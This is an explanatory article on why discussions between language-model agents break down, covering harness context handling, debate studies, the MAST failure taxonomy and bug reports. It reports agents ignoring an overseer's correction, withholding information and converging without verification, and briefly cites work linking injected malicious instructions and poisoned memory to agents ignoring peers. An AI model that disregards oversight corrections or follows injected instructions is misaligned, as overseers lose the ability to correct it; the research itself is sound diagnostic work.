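# Why discussions between language-model agents break down: memory, perception of others and responsiveness

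## How language models hold a discussion

A language model takes in text and produces more text that continues it. Developers create a discussion by running one or more models in turn and giving each participant the others' output. Each participant is an *agent*, a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time with a role, a task and some record of what has happened. That program, the *harness*, builds each prompt, stores the history and passes messages between agents. The text it gives a model for one call is the model's *context*, which is the only information about the discussion that the model has during that call. A *turn* is one message by one agent, and a *round* is one turn by every agent.

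Researchers have tried groups of language-model agents on mathematics, phishing detection, audits of smart contracts and clinical consultation. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of debate between agents up to July 2025 and found 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025. The agents in these groups often act as if they had not heard one another. For example, an agent may repeat a proposal that another agent refuted two rounds earlier, or give thanks for a correction and keep using the old figure. Much of this behaviour results from how the harness assembles each prompt.

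### Debate for a judge and debate for a better answer

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal to help people judge tasks too complicated to assess directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described two agents that take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. By analogy with complexity theory, they argued that a judge limited to polynomial time (a workload that grows modestly with the size of the question) could settle any question in the class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. Without the debate, the judge could settle only questions in the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be smaller. In their first experiment, a classifier identified handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to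 convince it.

Five years later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, left the judge out. They wanted the agents' own answer to improve, and their procedure became the pattern for most later work:

1. Put the same question to several copies of a model, each on its own.
2. Paste the other copies' answers into each copy's next prompt and ask for an updated answer.
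3. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The answers usually converge.

Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds of debate, with a version of GPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right and the debating group 81.8%. A majority vote among agents that did not communicate got 69.0%, so the exchange itself seems to account for most of the gain on this task. The evidence for debate is weaker in grade-school mathematics, where debate reached 85.0% and the majority vote 81.0% on one hundred problems, with error margins of nearly four points on each figure.

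In one of their examples, an agent at first corrects only part of its mistake. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 gems, and the other correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken agent adopted its number of rubies but kept its wrong rule for the emeralds and arrived at 560. It needed another exchange to reach 595.

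Agents need to behave differently in the two uses of debate. In the procedure of Du and colleagues, an agent should change its answer when another agent has the better argument. In a debate for a judge, each debater should keep defending its assigned side, and only the judge is meant to be persuaded. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told their debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, because otherwise both might end up arguing for the same position in different words. Their human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who questioned a single expert arguing for one answer did not improve. Weaker models acting as judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance (p = .068).

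A judge also needs a way to keep the same view when a debate has taught nothing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collects probabilities from judges, so that a confusing debate can end in low confidence instead of a confident mistake. If confusing debates do end that way, the paper describes debate as useful even where it cannot verify every answer.

### What a model knows when it writes

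Du and colleagues had to paste the answers into each prompt because a model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation every time. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent. Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so developers don't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier text again, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) as input. Google's *Manage application history* advises storing the whole exchange and selecting the relevant part for each call.

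An agent's only record of the discussion is what the harness puts into the prompt. Anthropic points out that a developer can write earlier turns under the model's name. The agent has no separate memory to check those turns against, and if the harness leaves something out, the context may not show that anything is missing.

A prompt for one turn usually contains the role, the task, a selection of the history, and the new messages. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a system in which several agents discuss the quality of a text and grade it, gives all agents the same template, with one slot for the role and one for the chat history. Model interfaces label messages "user" or "assistant", which suits a conversation between two parties. In a group, the harness has to put messages from several other agents under the "user" label. Du and colleagues introduced these messages as solutions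 "from other agents", without names, and the reply in the treasure-chest example refers to "one agent" and "another agent". An agent with such a prompt cannot keep track of which agents have been reliable.

An agent can also lose its earlier reasoning. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the interface removes this reasoning from past turns on the company's older models but keeps it by default on newer ones. In round 3, an agent on an older model therefore has its conclusion from round 2 but may not have the reasons for it.

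### One round, with two kinds of turn-taking

For example, when three agents take *simultaneous* turns, the harness starts round 3 by collecting the messages from round 2. It builds a prompt for each agent containing that agent's role, the task and those messages. It then calls the model once per prompt, holds the replies until all three are ready, and records them as round 3. No agent sees the others' round 3 messages before writing its own.

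Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, put this into a formula. Let $x$ be the task, $z_i^{(t)}$ the message of agent $i$ in round $t$, $Z^{(t)}$ all the messages of that round, and $\phi_i$ the properties of the agent's model. The next message is a draw from

$$P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid x,\, Z^{(t)},\, \phi_i).$$

In this setup, each agent sees only the task and the last round's messages. A correction made in round 2 therefore reaches every agent in round 3, but it reaches them in round 4 only if an agent repeated it in round 3. Many harnesses keep more of the discussion. Du and colleagues evidently did, since they report that in longer debates their models struggled with the whole record and mostly attended to the latest messages.

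Simultaneous turns also cause a problem that *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) calls state staleness. Each agent reasons from contributions that may already be out of date. Two agents can volunteer for the same job in the same round, or one can argue against a proposal that another is withdrawing.

With *sequential* turns, the harness adds each message to the history as soon as it is written, so the third speaker in a round has the first two speakers' new messages in its context. Agents can answer one another within a round, but they don't all write from the same information, and early messages can anchor later ones. Sequential turns also take longer. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) counts the steps as the number of agents times the number of rounds, so five agents in six rounds need thirty consecutive calls, while simultaneous turns need six steps. If the number of steps is fixed, each agent speaks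 less often than with simultaneous turns.

A harness can call agents one after another and still use simultaneous turns. In the experiments of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program generates one agent's message, stores it in a buffer, generates the other agent's message from the history up to the previous round, and only then reveals both. A *trace*, the logged record of a run, would show one message after the other, so a reader might conclude that the second agent ignored the first agent's message when it had not yet been shown that message. Among the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues classified, 47.0% used simultaneous turns, 42.4% sequential turns and 8.0% a mixture.

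### The arithmetic of forgetting

If five agents each write one 400-token message per round, a round adds 2,000 tokens and six rounds produce 12,000. A harness that keeps only the latest 8,000 tokens has dropped rounds 1 and 2 by the time the agents give their final answers. If the role and task descriptions must fit into the same 8,000 tokens, part of round 3 is dropped too.

When agents speak in turn, they lose old messages at different times. Suppose five agents are in a discussion, the harness keeps only the latest twenty messages, and the second speaker of round 2 made the decisive point in the seventh message. In round 6, the first two speakers still have that message in their contexts when they speak, but the last three do not. Those three may then reopen a matter that the first two regard as closed, and neither group's context explains the disagreement.

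These limits are small compared with the context windows of current models. Anthropic's newer models take up to a million tokens, more than eighty times the length of this discussion. Trimming what agents read still reduces cost. If turns are simultaneous and each agent rereads everything, it reads 0, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 10,000 tokens in the six rounds, or 30,000 in all. Five agents then read 150,000 tokens to write 12,000. Trimming also helps quality, because recall gets worse as a context fills up, an effect known as context rot. Agents that use tools fill even large windows. In a demonstration in *Context engineering*, by Anthropic's Isabella He (2026), a research agent reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, some 329,000 in total, before any discussion begins.

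What happens when a prompt is too long depends on the software. Anthropic's interface returns an error, whereas a chat program may drop messages without notice, starting with the oldest.

### What the usual remedies lose

A *summary* replaces old messages with a shorter account of them. In one variant of ChatEval, an extra model summarises the discussion after each round, and the harness adds the summary to every agent's history. Du and colleagues used summaries when five or more agents exceeded the context limit, and their results improved. However, 86.1% of the designs in the review by Motger and colleagues pass messages on word for word, and only 10.6% summarise them.

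Isabella He describes such compression as "lossy by design" and warns that it can remove details whose importance shows only later. In a discussion, a single objection that includes a figure could be lost this way. For example, a summary might reduce four messages in favour of a plan and one that gives its true cost to "broad support, with some concern about cost". If the agents share a summary, any mistake in it also reaches all of them at once.

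An agent with a *scratchpad* writes notes to a file outside its context and reads them back later. The notes survive any trimming of the context, but they hold only what the agent thought worth recording. If it notes a figure in round 1 that is corrected in the discussion in round 2, the file keeps the wrong figure until someone edits it. If the scratchpad is private, the other agents do not know what it contains.

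A *shared board* is a file or list that all agents can read and write. It helps the agents that read it, but unless the harness makes them do so before each turn, a posted correction can go unread, and its author may wrongly assume the others have seen it. Boards can also lose the order and authorship of entries, and one agent can overwrite another's entries.

Some harnesses delete only old tool results, which Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends for agents that use tools heavily. This is fairly safe for a file that the agent can open again. But the agent can't recover a deleted message from another agent in an earlier round unless the harness has stored it and offers a way to look it up.

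Keeping the whole conversation in memory is not enough either. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) found that models relied on their own early wrong answers even after information refuting those answers had arrived in the same conversation.

### Three ways to lose one correction

Suppose a company needs 10,000 valves and uses three agents to choose a supplier. One agent is responsible for price, one for quality and one for delivery. Arden offers the valves at €9.10 each and Belmont at €9.40, and their offers are otherwise equal. Both prices are in the task description, which the harness repeats in every prompt. The agents talk for five rounds with simultaneous turns and then vote.

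An *overseer* is any agent or person who watches a discussion to correct it. Papers also call this role moderator, supervisor or judge. In round 2 the overseer writes that Arden's quote leaves out freight of €0.80 a valve. Arden's real price is €9.90, and choosing it would cost the company €5,000 more than choosing Belmont. The group chooses Arden in each of the following runs.

**Two of the agents never receive the correction.** The harness forwards the overseer's message only to the price agent, because the message is about price. In round 3 the price agent switches to Belmont "in view of the freight point" and does not explain further, since it assumes that the others have read the same message. The others see a price specialist prefer the higher listed price, treat this as a mistake and outvote it two to one. This is a *state-perception defect*, in which an agent has a missing or wrong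 picture of what others know, intend or have done. Here the price agent is wrong about what the others know, and they cannot tell that it has information they lack.

**The correction is gone by round 4.** This time all three agents receive the message, but the harness passes on only the previous round. In round 3 each agent acknowledges the freight problem and promises to take it into account, but none repeats the figure. The round 4 prompts therefore contain the promises without the figure, along with the task description, which still lists Arden at €9.10. The agents go back to the listed prices and agree on Arden. A *memory defect* occurs when something said or done earlier is no longer in the agent's context, or is there but the agent does not use it. In this run, the harness kept the task description, which contained the error, and dropped the correction. If the overseer had been able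 to correct the task description, dropping earlier rounds would have done no harm.

**The agents read the correction but do not act on it.** The harness now keeps every message until the vote. The price agent calls freight a fair point but still concludes that Arden is the cheapest. The other two cite the price agent and vote the same way. An agent has a *responsiveness defect* when a message is in its context but does not change its reply or action as the message's content warrants. The agent may ignore the message, as the price agent did with the overseer's correction, or copy it uncritically, as the other two did with the price agent's conclusion.

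Estornell and Liu offer a theoretical account of how a sound message can lose in this way. They assume that a model first infers some underlying idea $\theta$ from its context (say, "Arden is cheaper") and then writes from that idea. The probability of the next message becomes

$$P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid x, Z^{(t)}, \phi_i) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j^{(t)} \mid \theta, \phi_i).$$

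The product at the end represents the influence of the other messages, with a separate factor for each. For example, suppose the overseer's correction counts as one more message and fits "Belmont is cheaper" five times as well as "Arden is cheaper". If each of the three agents' messages fits "Arden is cheaper" twice as well as the opposite, their combined factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the group outweighs the overseer by 8 to 5. The product treats every message as new evidence, even if one agent copied another. It is unknown whether real models combine messages this way, because the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt has no further influence once the idea is inferred.

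There is no sharp line between memory and responsiveness defects when the neglected message is still in the context. Because the model is stateless, a researcher can test which defect is present by rebuilding the exact prompt that the price agent had before the vote and asking what the overseer said about Arden, without altering the original run. If the agent cannot produce the freight figure, it has a memory defect. If it states the figure correctly but still voted for Arden in the original run, it has a responsiveness defect. The test is imperfect because the question itself directs the model to the passage it had neglected.

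The overseer was right and spoke in time in every run, but a score based on final choices would rate its contribution at zero each time. The public messages do not reliably distinguish the cases either. An agent that acknowledges the freight point in round 3 but finally votes for Arden may have lost the figure or disregarded it. To tell which, an investigator needs the prompt that the harness built for each call, which a trace of only the messages omits.

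## Coded transcripts and bug reports

Researchers who study how discussions fail usually start with runs that ended badly. They read the traces and label what went wrong in each, a method social scientists call coding. Bug trackers are a second source of evidence, where developers and users describe faults in the harness, some of which leave no sign in the agents' messages.

### MAST and its fourteen failure modes

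Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a set of labels that several later studies apply or criticise. They named it MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Human experts first read 150 traces and settled on 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The experts' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

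$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the actual rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by guessing but actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is 0.88.

A language model then applied the labels to a larger collection. The published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (ready-made harnesses), each marked yes or no for every mode. The agents worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks, using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced.

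Four of the modes come close to the memory, state-perception and responsiveness defects:

| Failure mode | What happens in the trace | Nearest defect | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | An agent disregards recent messages and goes back to an earlier point in the discussion | Memory | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again and loses its progress | Memory | 2.2% |
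| Information withholding | An agent has a fact that others need and does not pass it on | State perception | 0.8% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has contributed | Responsiveness | 1.9% |

The last column gives shares of all the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to another system, reports the same figures, so the two papers are best treated as one measurement.

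In one trace, an agent with access to a phone service knows the required username format but does not tell the supervising agent, which doesn't ask. Several login attempts fail and the supervisor gives up. The first agent may have assumed that the supervisor knew the format, which would make this a state-perception defect, but the messages don't show whether it assumed this.

The four modes together make up less than 8% of the failures, but forgetting and not listening may be more common than this suggests, because the same defects can appear under other labels. The most common mode is step repetition, at 15.7%, and an agent that repeats a finished step may have lost the record of it. Another 13.2% are mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, a label that could cover an agent that calls a correction fair and then votes as before. Withholding is also easy to miss, because a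 coder can notice it only if the trace shows that the agent had the fact.

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the models. ChatDev imitates a software company whose agents have roles such as programmer and reviewer. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of small programming projects from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a workflow that sent work back for revision until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the same changes added less than two percentage points to a starting rate of 89.6%. In AG2, a group of agents that solves mathematics problems, a prompt that asked for verification raised the success rate with GPT-4 from about 85% to about 90%, while a new division of labour with a separate verifier made no clear difference. Prompts and workflows evidently matter, but even the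 best version of ChatDev failed on most of the small projects, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failures need more sophisticated solutions.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that developers cannot use MAST to predict which of the 14 failure modes a system is likely to show from its design alone, because the taxonomy classifies failures after they have happened.

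Some runs fail because of format errors rather than a breakdown in discussion. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for multi-agent methods, analyzes error logs from AgentVerse, a harness that first prompts a model to list the agents it needs in a fixed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 52.9% of the failures on one set of general-knowledge questions and 57.4% on a set of mathematics problems. In those runs, the group never produced a final answer.

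### Labelling 3,211 failed debates

MAST covers many kinds of joint work, including software projects with a fixed sequence of jobs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) focused on debate in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, programming, and questions that require several linked facts. The runs produced 3,543 wrong answers, and the taxonomy is based on the traces of the 3,211 that came from debates lasting more than one round.

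The debaters were Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-12B, Qwen-14B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The numbers before the "B" are parameter counts in billions, and five of the seven models have 20 billion or fewer. No proprietary frontier model took part, so it's unclear how far the failure rates apply to stronger agents.

Most non-programming tasks used the same procedure. Three, five or seven agents first answered independently and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In each later round, they read one another's previous answers, confidence ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. The debate ended when they agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator that had not taken part in the debate chose the final answer.

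Pitre and colleagues did not write the detailed labels in advance. They built them from the traces:

1. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed trace on a "card", which recorded changes of answer, failed corrections and the agents responsible.
2. The model proposed three to eight short tags for each trace, each with evidence.
3. The model sorted the tags into six broad categories that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and it could leave a tag unsorted. A program then merged near-duplicates.
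4. The researchers grouped the unsorted tags by similarity, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether a group needed a new label. They also split labels that had become very large.

To check the result, the researchers drew 200 failed traces at random and gave each to three human annotators. The annotators first described the errors in their own words, before seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they found fitted one of its detailed labels. They then labelled the traces using the taxonomy. On the detailed labels, the overlap between annotators (labels in common divided by all labels used) was 0.73. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the final human labels. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that are found. For the six broad categories, the overlap was 0.82 and F1 was 0.91.

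These scores are good for such a task and suggest that the pipeline identifies roughly the same things as people do. They do not measure whether people can identify why a debate failed.

*Recovery failures* are the most common category, appearing in 94.9% of the failed debates. In these, an error, disagreement or correction comes up, but the group fails to detect, repair or keep the better-supported answer. *Consensus failures*, in which the group settles on an answer in a faulty way, are next, at 83.4%. The most common detailed labels are wrong framing that persists after a correction (62.1%) and *premature consensus* (59.6%), which is agreement before the group has examined the available evidence or dissent. One trace can have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

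Labels for poor communication in the narrow sense are much rarer. Poor information sharing appears in 29 traces and sycophancy in one. The low count for information sharing is unsurprising because in many of these debates all agents had the same material. The count for sycophancy depends on how the researchers defined their labels. The label "social convergence without verification", for agents that agree because others agree, covers 1,053 traces. A reader who sees an agent give way can't easily tell whether it was deferring or persuaded.

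### Successful debates contain errors too

To check whether successful runs contain the same errors as failed ones, Pitre and colleagues sampled 500 correct debates of more than one round from the six non-programming datasets. GPT-5.4-nano, which was not told how each debate had ended, listed every error it could support with a quotation. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the correct debates. The table compares these debates with 2,277 failed debates from the same datasets, weighted to give the same mix of tasks.

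| Type of error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Pitre and colleagues infer from this that successful groups make as many mistakes as unsuccessful ones but recover from more of them. The idea is plausible, but the figures probably overstate the difference, because part of it follows from how failure to recover is defined. Debates stop when the agents agree, so one that continues past the first round usually contains a disagreement. If it then ends with the wrong answer, a coder can nearly always say that the group failed to recover.

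The labelling procedures also differed. The prompt for failed debates stated that the run had failed and asked the model to explain why, whereas the prompt for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. Communication errors appeared more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mainly to minor problems that the model flagged only when given the prompt for successful debates, and they advise interpreting only the large differences. The equal rates of reasoning errors are therefore not firm evidence that both groups reason equally well.

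A smaller set of debates in the same paper also casts doubt on one of the large gaps. In the main comparison, premature consensus appears in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The smaller set, assembled for another experiment, contains 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. A model labelled all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes and found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Blind labelling may have removed the gap, or matching the questions may have done so, since a hard question can lead both to hasty agreement and to a wrong answer. The label was also worded more strictly for the smaller set.

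Counting answers requires no such judgement, and the counts support a more limited version of the conclusion. Groups whose majority was wrong after the first round ended with the right answer about a third of the time, while those whose majority was right stayed right about nine times in ten. In 13.5% of debates, the group overrode a correct minority and ended up wrong. In 5.8%, a group with a correct minority switched to the right answer. Overridden minorities were more common with seven agents than with three (17.7% against 11.4%), and these switches to the right answer were less common (2.5% against 7.9%). A larger group is more likely to include an agent that is right, which could explain some of the increase in overridden minorities but not the drop in switches to the right answer.

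These counts still do not show that any agent failed to listen. An agent in the minority may have the right answer but give a poor reason for it, leaving the others little reason to change their minds.

### What changes in the second round

In round 1 the agents work independently, so any error there belongs to a single agent. Pitre and colleagues found the most errors in round 2, the first round in which the agents have read each other's answers. Reasoning and evidence errors became less common in that round, while consensus errors became more common. In later rounds, recovery failures made up a growing share of errors.

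This fits the idea that individual mistakes turn into group mistakes at the first exchange. The peak also has a simpler cause. Every debate in the set has a second round but fewer have a fourth or fifth, so the change in the mix of errors is more informative than the fall in their number.

Debates that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. Agents that agree at once have probably received an easier question, so this gap doesn't show that discussion is harmful. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness once discussion began. Between the first and final rounds, it rose by 10.5 points to an average of 89 in debates that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points to an average of 93 in those that ended right.

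The labels record the round in which each error occurred, so the researchers could also examine the order of errors. After premature consensus, an ignored correction followed in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate at the same point in comparable debates without premature consensus. After an ignored correction, premature consensus followed in 60.4% of cases, 1.22 times the comparison rate. Early agreement may make agents less willing to consider corrections, or a misleading question may cause both errors. Pitre and colleagues state that these patterns do not establish causality.

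The order of events can still help with prediction. Using the 304 paired debates, the researchers trained a statistical model to warn of an error one round ahead. It used none of the text, only features such as who had changed answers, how the group was split and how confident the agents were. For premature consensus, it scored 0.75 at distinguishing cases where the error followed from cases where it did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1-mini, which read all the messages up to that point, scored 0.57. Such a warning does not require knowing why the agents are about to agree.

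MAST labels are less useful for studying the order of errors, because each label applies to a whole trace and does not show when the error occurred. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) had to mark the first occurrence of every error themselves. To test whether one error caused another, they repaired the earlier error and reran the trace to see whether the later one disappeared.

### Moderators and supervisors

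Moderator or hierarchy failure appears in 42.5% of the failed debates and 12.0% of the successful ones in the comparison by Pitre and colleagues. The label mostly concerns something other than bad moderation, so these figures don't show that bad moderation ruins many debates.

Of the 3,211 failed debates, 1,379 carry the label. In 856 of these, the detailed description is "unstable coordination", meaning the group drifted or kept changing direction. Weak oversight, such as failing to ask the right follow-up question, appears in 348, and a bad final selection in 219. In the standard debates, the moderator could not have steadied the group because it took no part in the discussion before the final choice.

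In the runs with a hierarchy, a supervisor read the responses, asked questions, gave guidance and could make the final decision. Pitre and colleagues compared groups with and without a supervisor on the same questions, so this part of their work is an experiment and can show the effect of hierarchy itself. Hierarchy reduced oscillation, in which a group keeps switching between answers, but did not reduce overall failure, so it seems that a group with a supervisor can still settle on a wrong answer.

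On general-knowledge questions, groups with a supervisor got 68% right with either three or five agents, compared with 67% for three agents and 62% for five in ordinary debate. On medical questions, they got 58% right at both sizes, compared with 65% for three agents and 63% for five in groups that saw only the question. Most of these figures are based on about a hundred questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

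Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures either, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures the most. On questions that require several linked facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Many of the groups without retrieval apparently failed because no member had the facts, and a better discussion could not have supplied them.

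### Defects in the code

Traces usually record what agents wrote, while bug reports can show how the harness handled that text. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 open-source projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and manual review reduced these to 944.

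Problems with orchestration and execution, such as agents running in the wrong order, make up 22.0% of the 944 reports. Memory and state problems come second at 14.7%. Of the memory and state reports, 42 describe lost context and 36 describe agents that see different or outdated versions of shared information. Only 2.6% of all reports are classified as communication problems, but failed handoffs between agents count under orchestration.

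A report from the PraisonAI project describes a handoff that failed because two steps ran in the wrong order. After a user sent a message, the first agent's model decided to pass the work to a second agent. The program carried out the handoff before adding the user's message to the chat history, so the second agent worked from a history without the request, and the handoff returned no task. The conversation record would later include the message, making the second agent appear to have ignored it.

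Other reports describe similar faults. In Agno, a team's shared context disappeared whenever work moved to the next agent. In Google's agent development kit, the program did not properly combine the updates that parallel agents made to the shared state, so some contributions were missing at the end. Another fault in the kit labelled agents' responses as user input, so other agents misread who had written them.

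A bug in PraisonAI made agents appear to disobey an instruction. A user complained that they kept using the domain example.com instead of the one they had been given. The instruction did not pass from the agents' memory to their tools, which fell back on a default value in the code. Someone coding the transcript from the messages alone would probably have blamed the agents, and a more forceful prompt would not have helped.

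The percentages describe what people reported, not how often runs fail. People will probably report a crash, but they may never report a message that an agent quietly loses. Rehman and colleagues included only closed reports from projects with at least 3,000 stars on GitHub. They could identify a cause in only 57.2% of the cases, and one author did most of the coding.

The model that filtered the reports may also have missed relevant ones. In a random trial sample of 500 reports, two people judged 102 (about 20%) to be relevant, while the final collection kept only 4% of all reports. The model agreed with the people on 90.4% of the trial sample, but the published totals imply that it missed 20 of the 102 relevant reports and wrongly selected 28 others. In the full collection, people reviewed only the reports the model had selected, so they could not recover those it had missed. The collection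 is therefore good evidence that these bugs exist, but it gives only a weak indication of how common they are.

### When "ignored" means "never delivered"

In the first valve-buying run, the harness passed the overseer's correction to only one of the three agents, and the other two outvoted that agent. A coder with the full list of messages would see a correction followed by two votes against it, and "ignored other agent's input" would be the obvious label. That label would be wrong, because the two agents never saw the correction.

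The same confusion can arise in the debates of Pitre and colleagues. In later rounds, their template gives each agent its own and the other agents' answers and reasoning from the previous round. An objection that nobody repeats therefore drops out of the prompts after one round, though it remains in the trace that the labelling model reads. Their label for corrective signals that agents do not incorporate covers 494 failed debates, but the published counts do not separate corrections that were still in an agent's prompt from those that had dropped out.

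If a message never reached the agent, developers need to fix its delivery, but if it arrived and later dropped out of the prompt, they need to change what the harness keeps. A coder should therefore check the agent's prompt before labelling a message "ignored".

Even when a label is correct, the behavior it describes can have several causes. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring groups of agents, links three kinds of attack to agents ignoring input from their peers: malicious instructions given directly, malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, and false entries in an agent's memory. Coding a transcript can show that an agent ignored its peers and, if the labels include times, what happened beforehand, but it cannot show that the agent would have answered differently without the attack or that the group would have succeeded if the agent had listened.

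### Checking labels made by a model

Large studies depend on language models for labelling, because people cannot read thousands of long traces. The quality of the labels varies greatly with the model and the procedure. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.77 between human experts and their best automatic annotator, a model that had been given examples. Hou and colleagues obtained much worse results when they gave five open-weight models or model families the MAST definitions and a trace, with F1 scores from 14.2 to 37.7 out of 100.

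In that test, Gemma-3-27B was right on 69% of its yes-or-no decisions but found fewer than 6% of the errors marked in the reference labels. Accuracy can be misleading here because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a model that nearly always answers "no" is usually right. Researchers who relied on such a model would conclude that ignored messages hardly ever occur.

Pitre and colleagues also found that models were unreliable when they labeled whole traces without the intermediate steps of the pipeline. The models did worst on detailed labels that required tracing an error to a particular turn or deciding whether a later reply had repaired it. A coder has to make these decisions to tell whether an agent took up a correction.

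Repeating the labelling is another useful check. When Pitre and colleagues had premature consensus labelled twice, using nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels matched for 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). When both sets marked premature consensus in a debate, they had it starting in the same round about 80% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two harnesses could therefore come from the labelling alone.

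## Experiments on memory

An agent may reopen a settled question because the harness cut the text that settled it, because a summary distorted that text, or because the model didn't use the text even though the prompt contained it in full. These cases can look alike in a trace, but experiments can separate them by changing only what the agent's context contains.

### One instruction spread over several turns

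Laban and Hayashi studied cases where a model doesn't use text that is present in its conversation with a simulated user. They took 600 complete instructions and split each into "shards", pieces that together contain the same information. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give his rate, his target and the melting rate. The simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn, and the conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out. A model that answers too early can therefore try again as the user reveals more.

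Nothing leaves the context during these conversations, yet scores across 15 models and six kinds of task were on average 39% lower than when the original instruction was given in one message. The wording of the shards explains little of this fall, because models given all the shards at once, as a list, kept 95.1% of their original score. Most of the fall came from inconsistency. Scores in the models' best runs dropped by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two shards was enough to cause the problem.

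Laban and Hayashi then tried repeating the earlier turns. In the SNOWBALL condition, every user message restates all the shards revealed so far. In RECAP, the conversation runs as before and one final message restates everything. The scores cover four of the six tasks:

| Model | Original instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
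| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

SNOWBALL restored 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while RECAP restored 44% and 52%, respectively. GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower with RECAP than with the list of all shards, although the final RECAP message contains the same facts. The main difference is the conversation before that message, so the earlier turns themselves seem to lower the score. Laban and Hayashi consider RECAP unrealistic because there is no way to tell in advance which message in a chat will be the user's last. In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, the end is set in advance, so the harness could restate the facts just before the vote.

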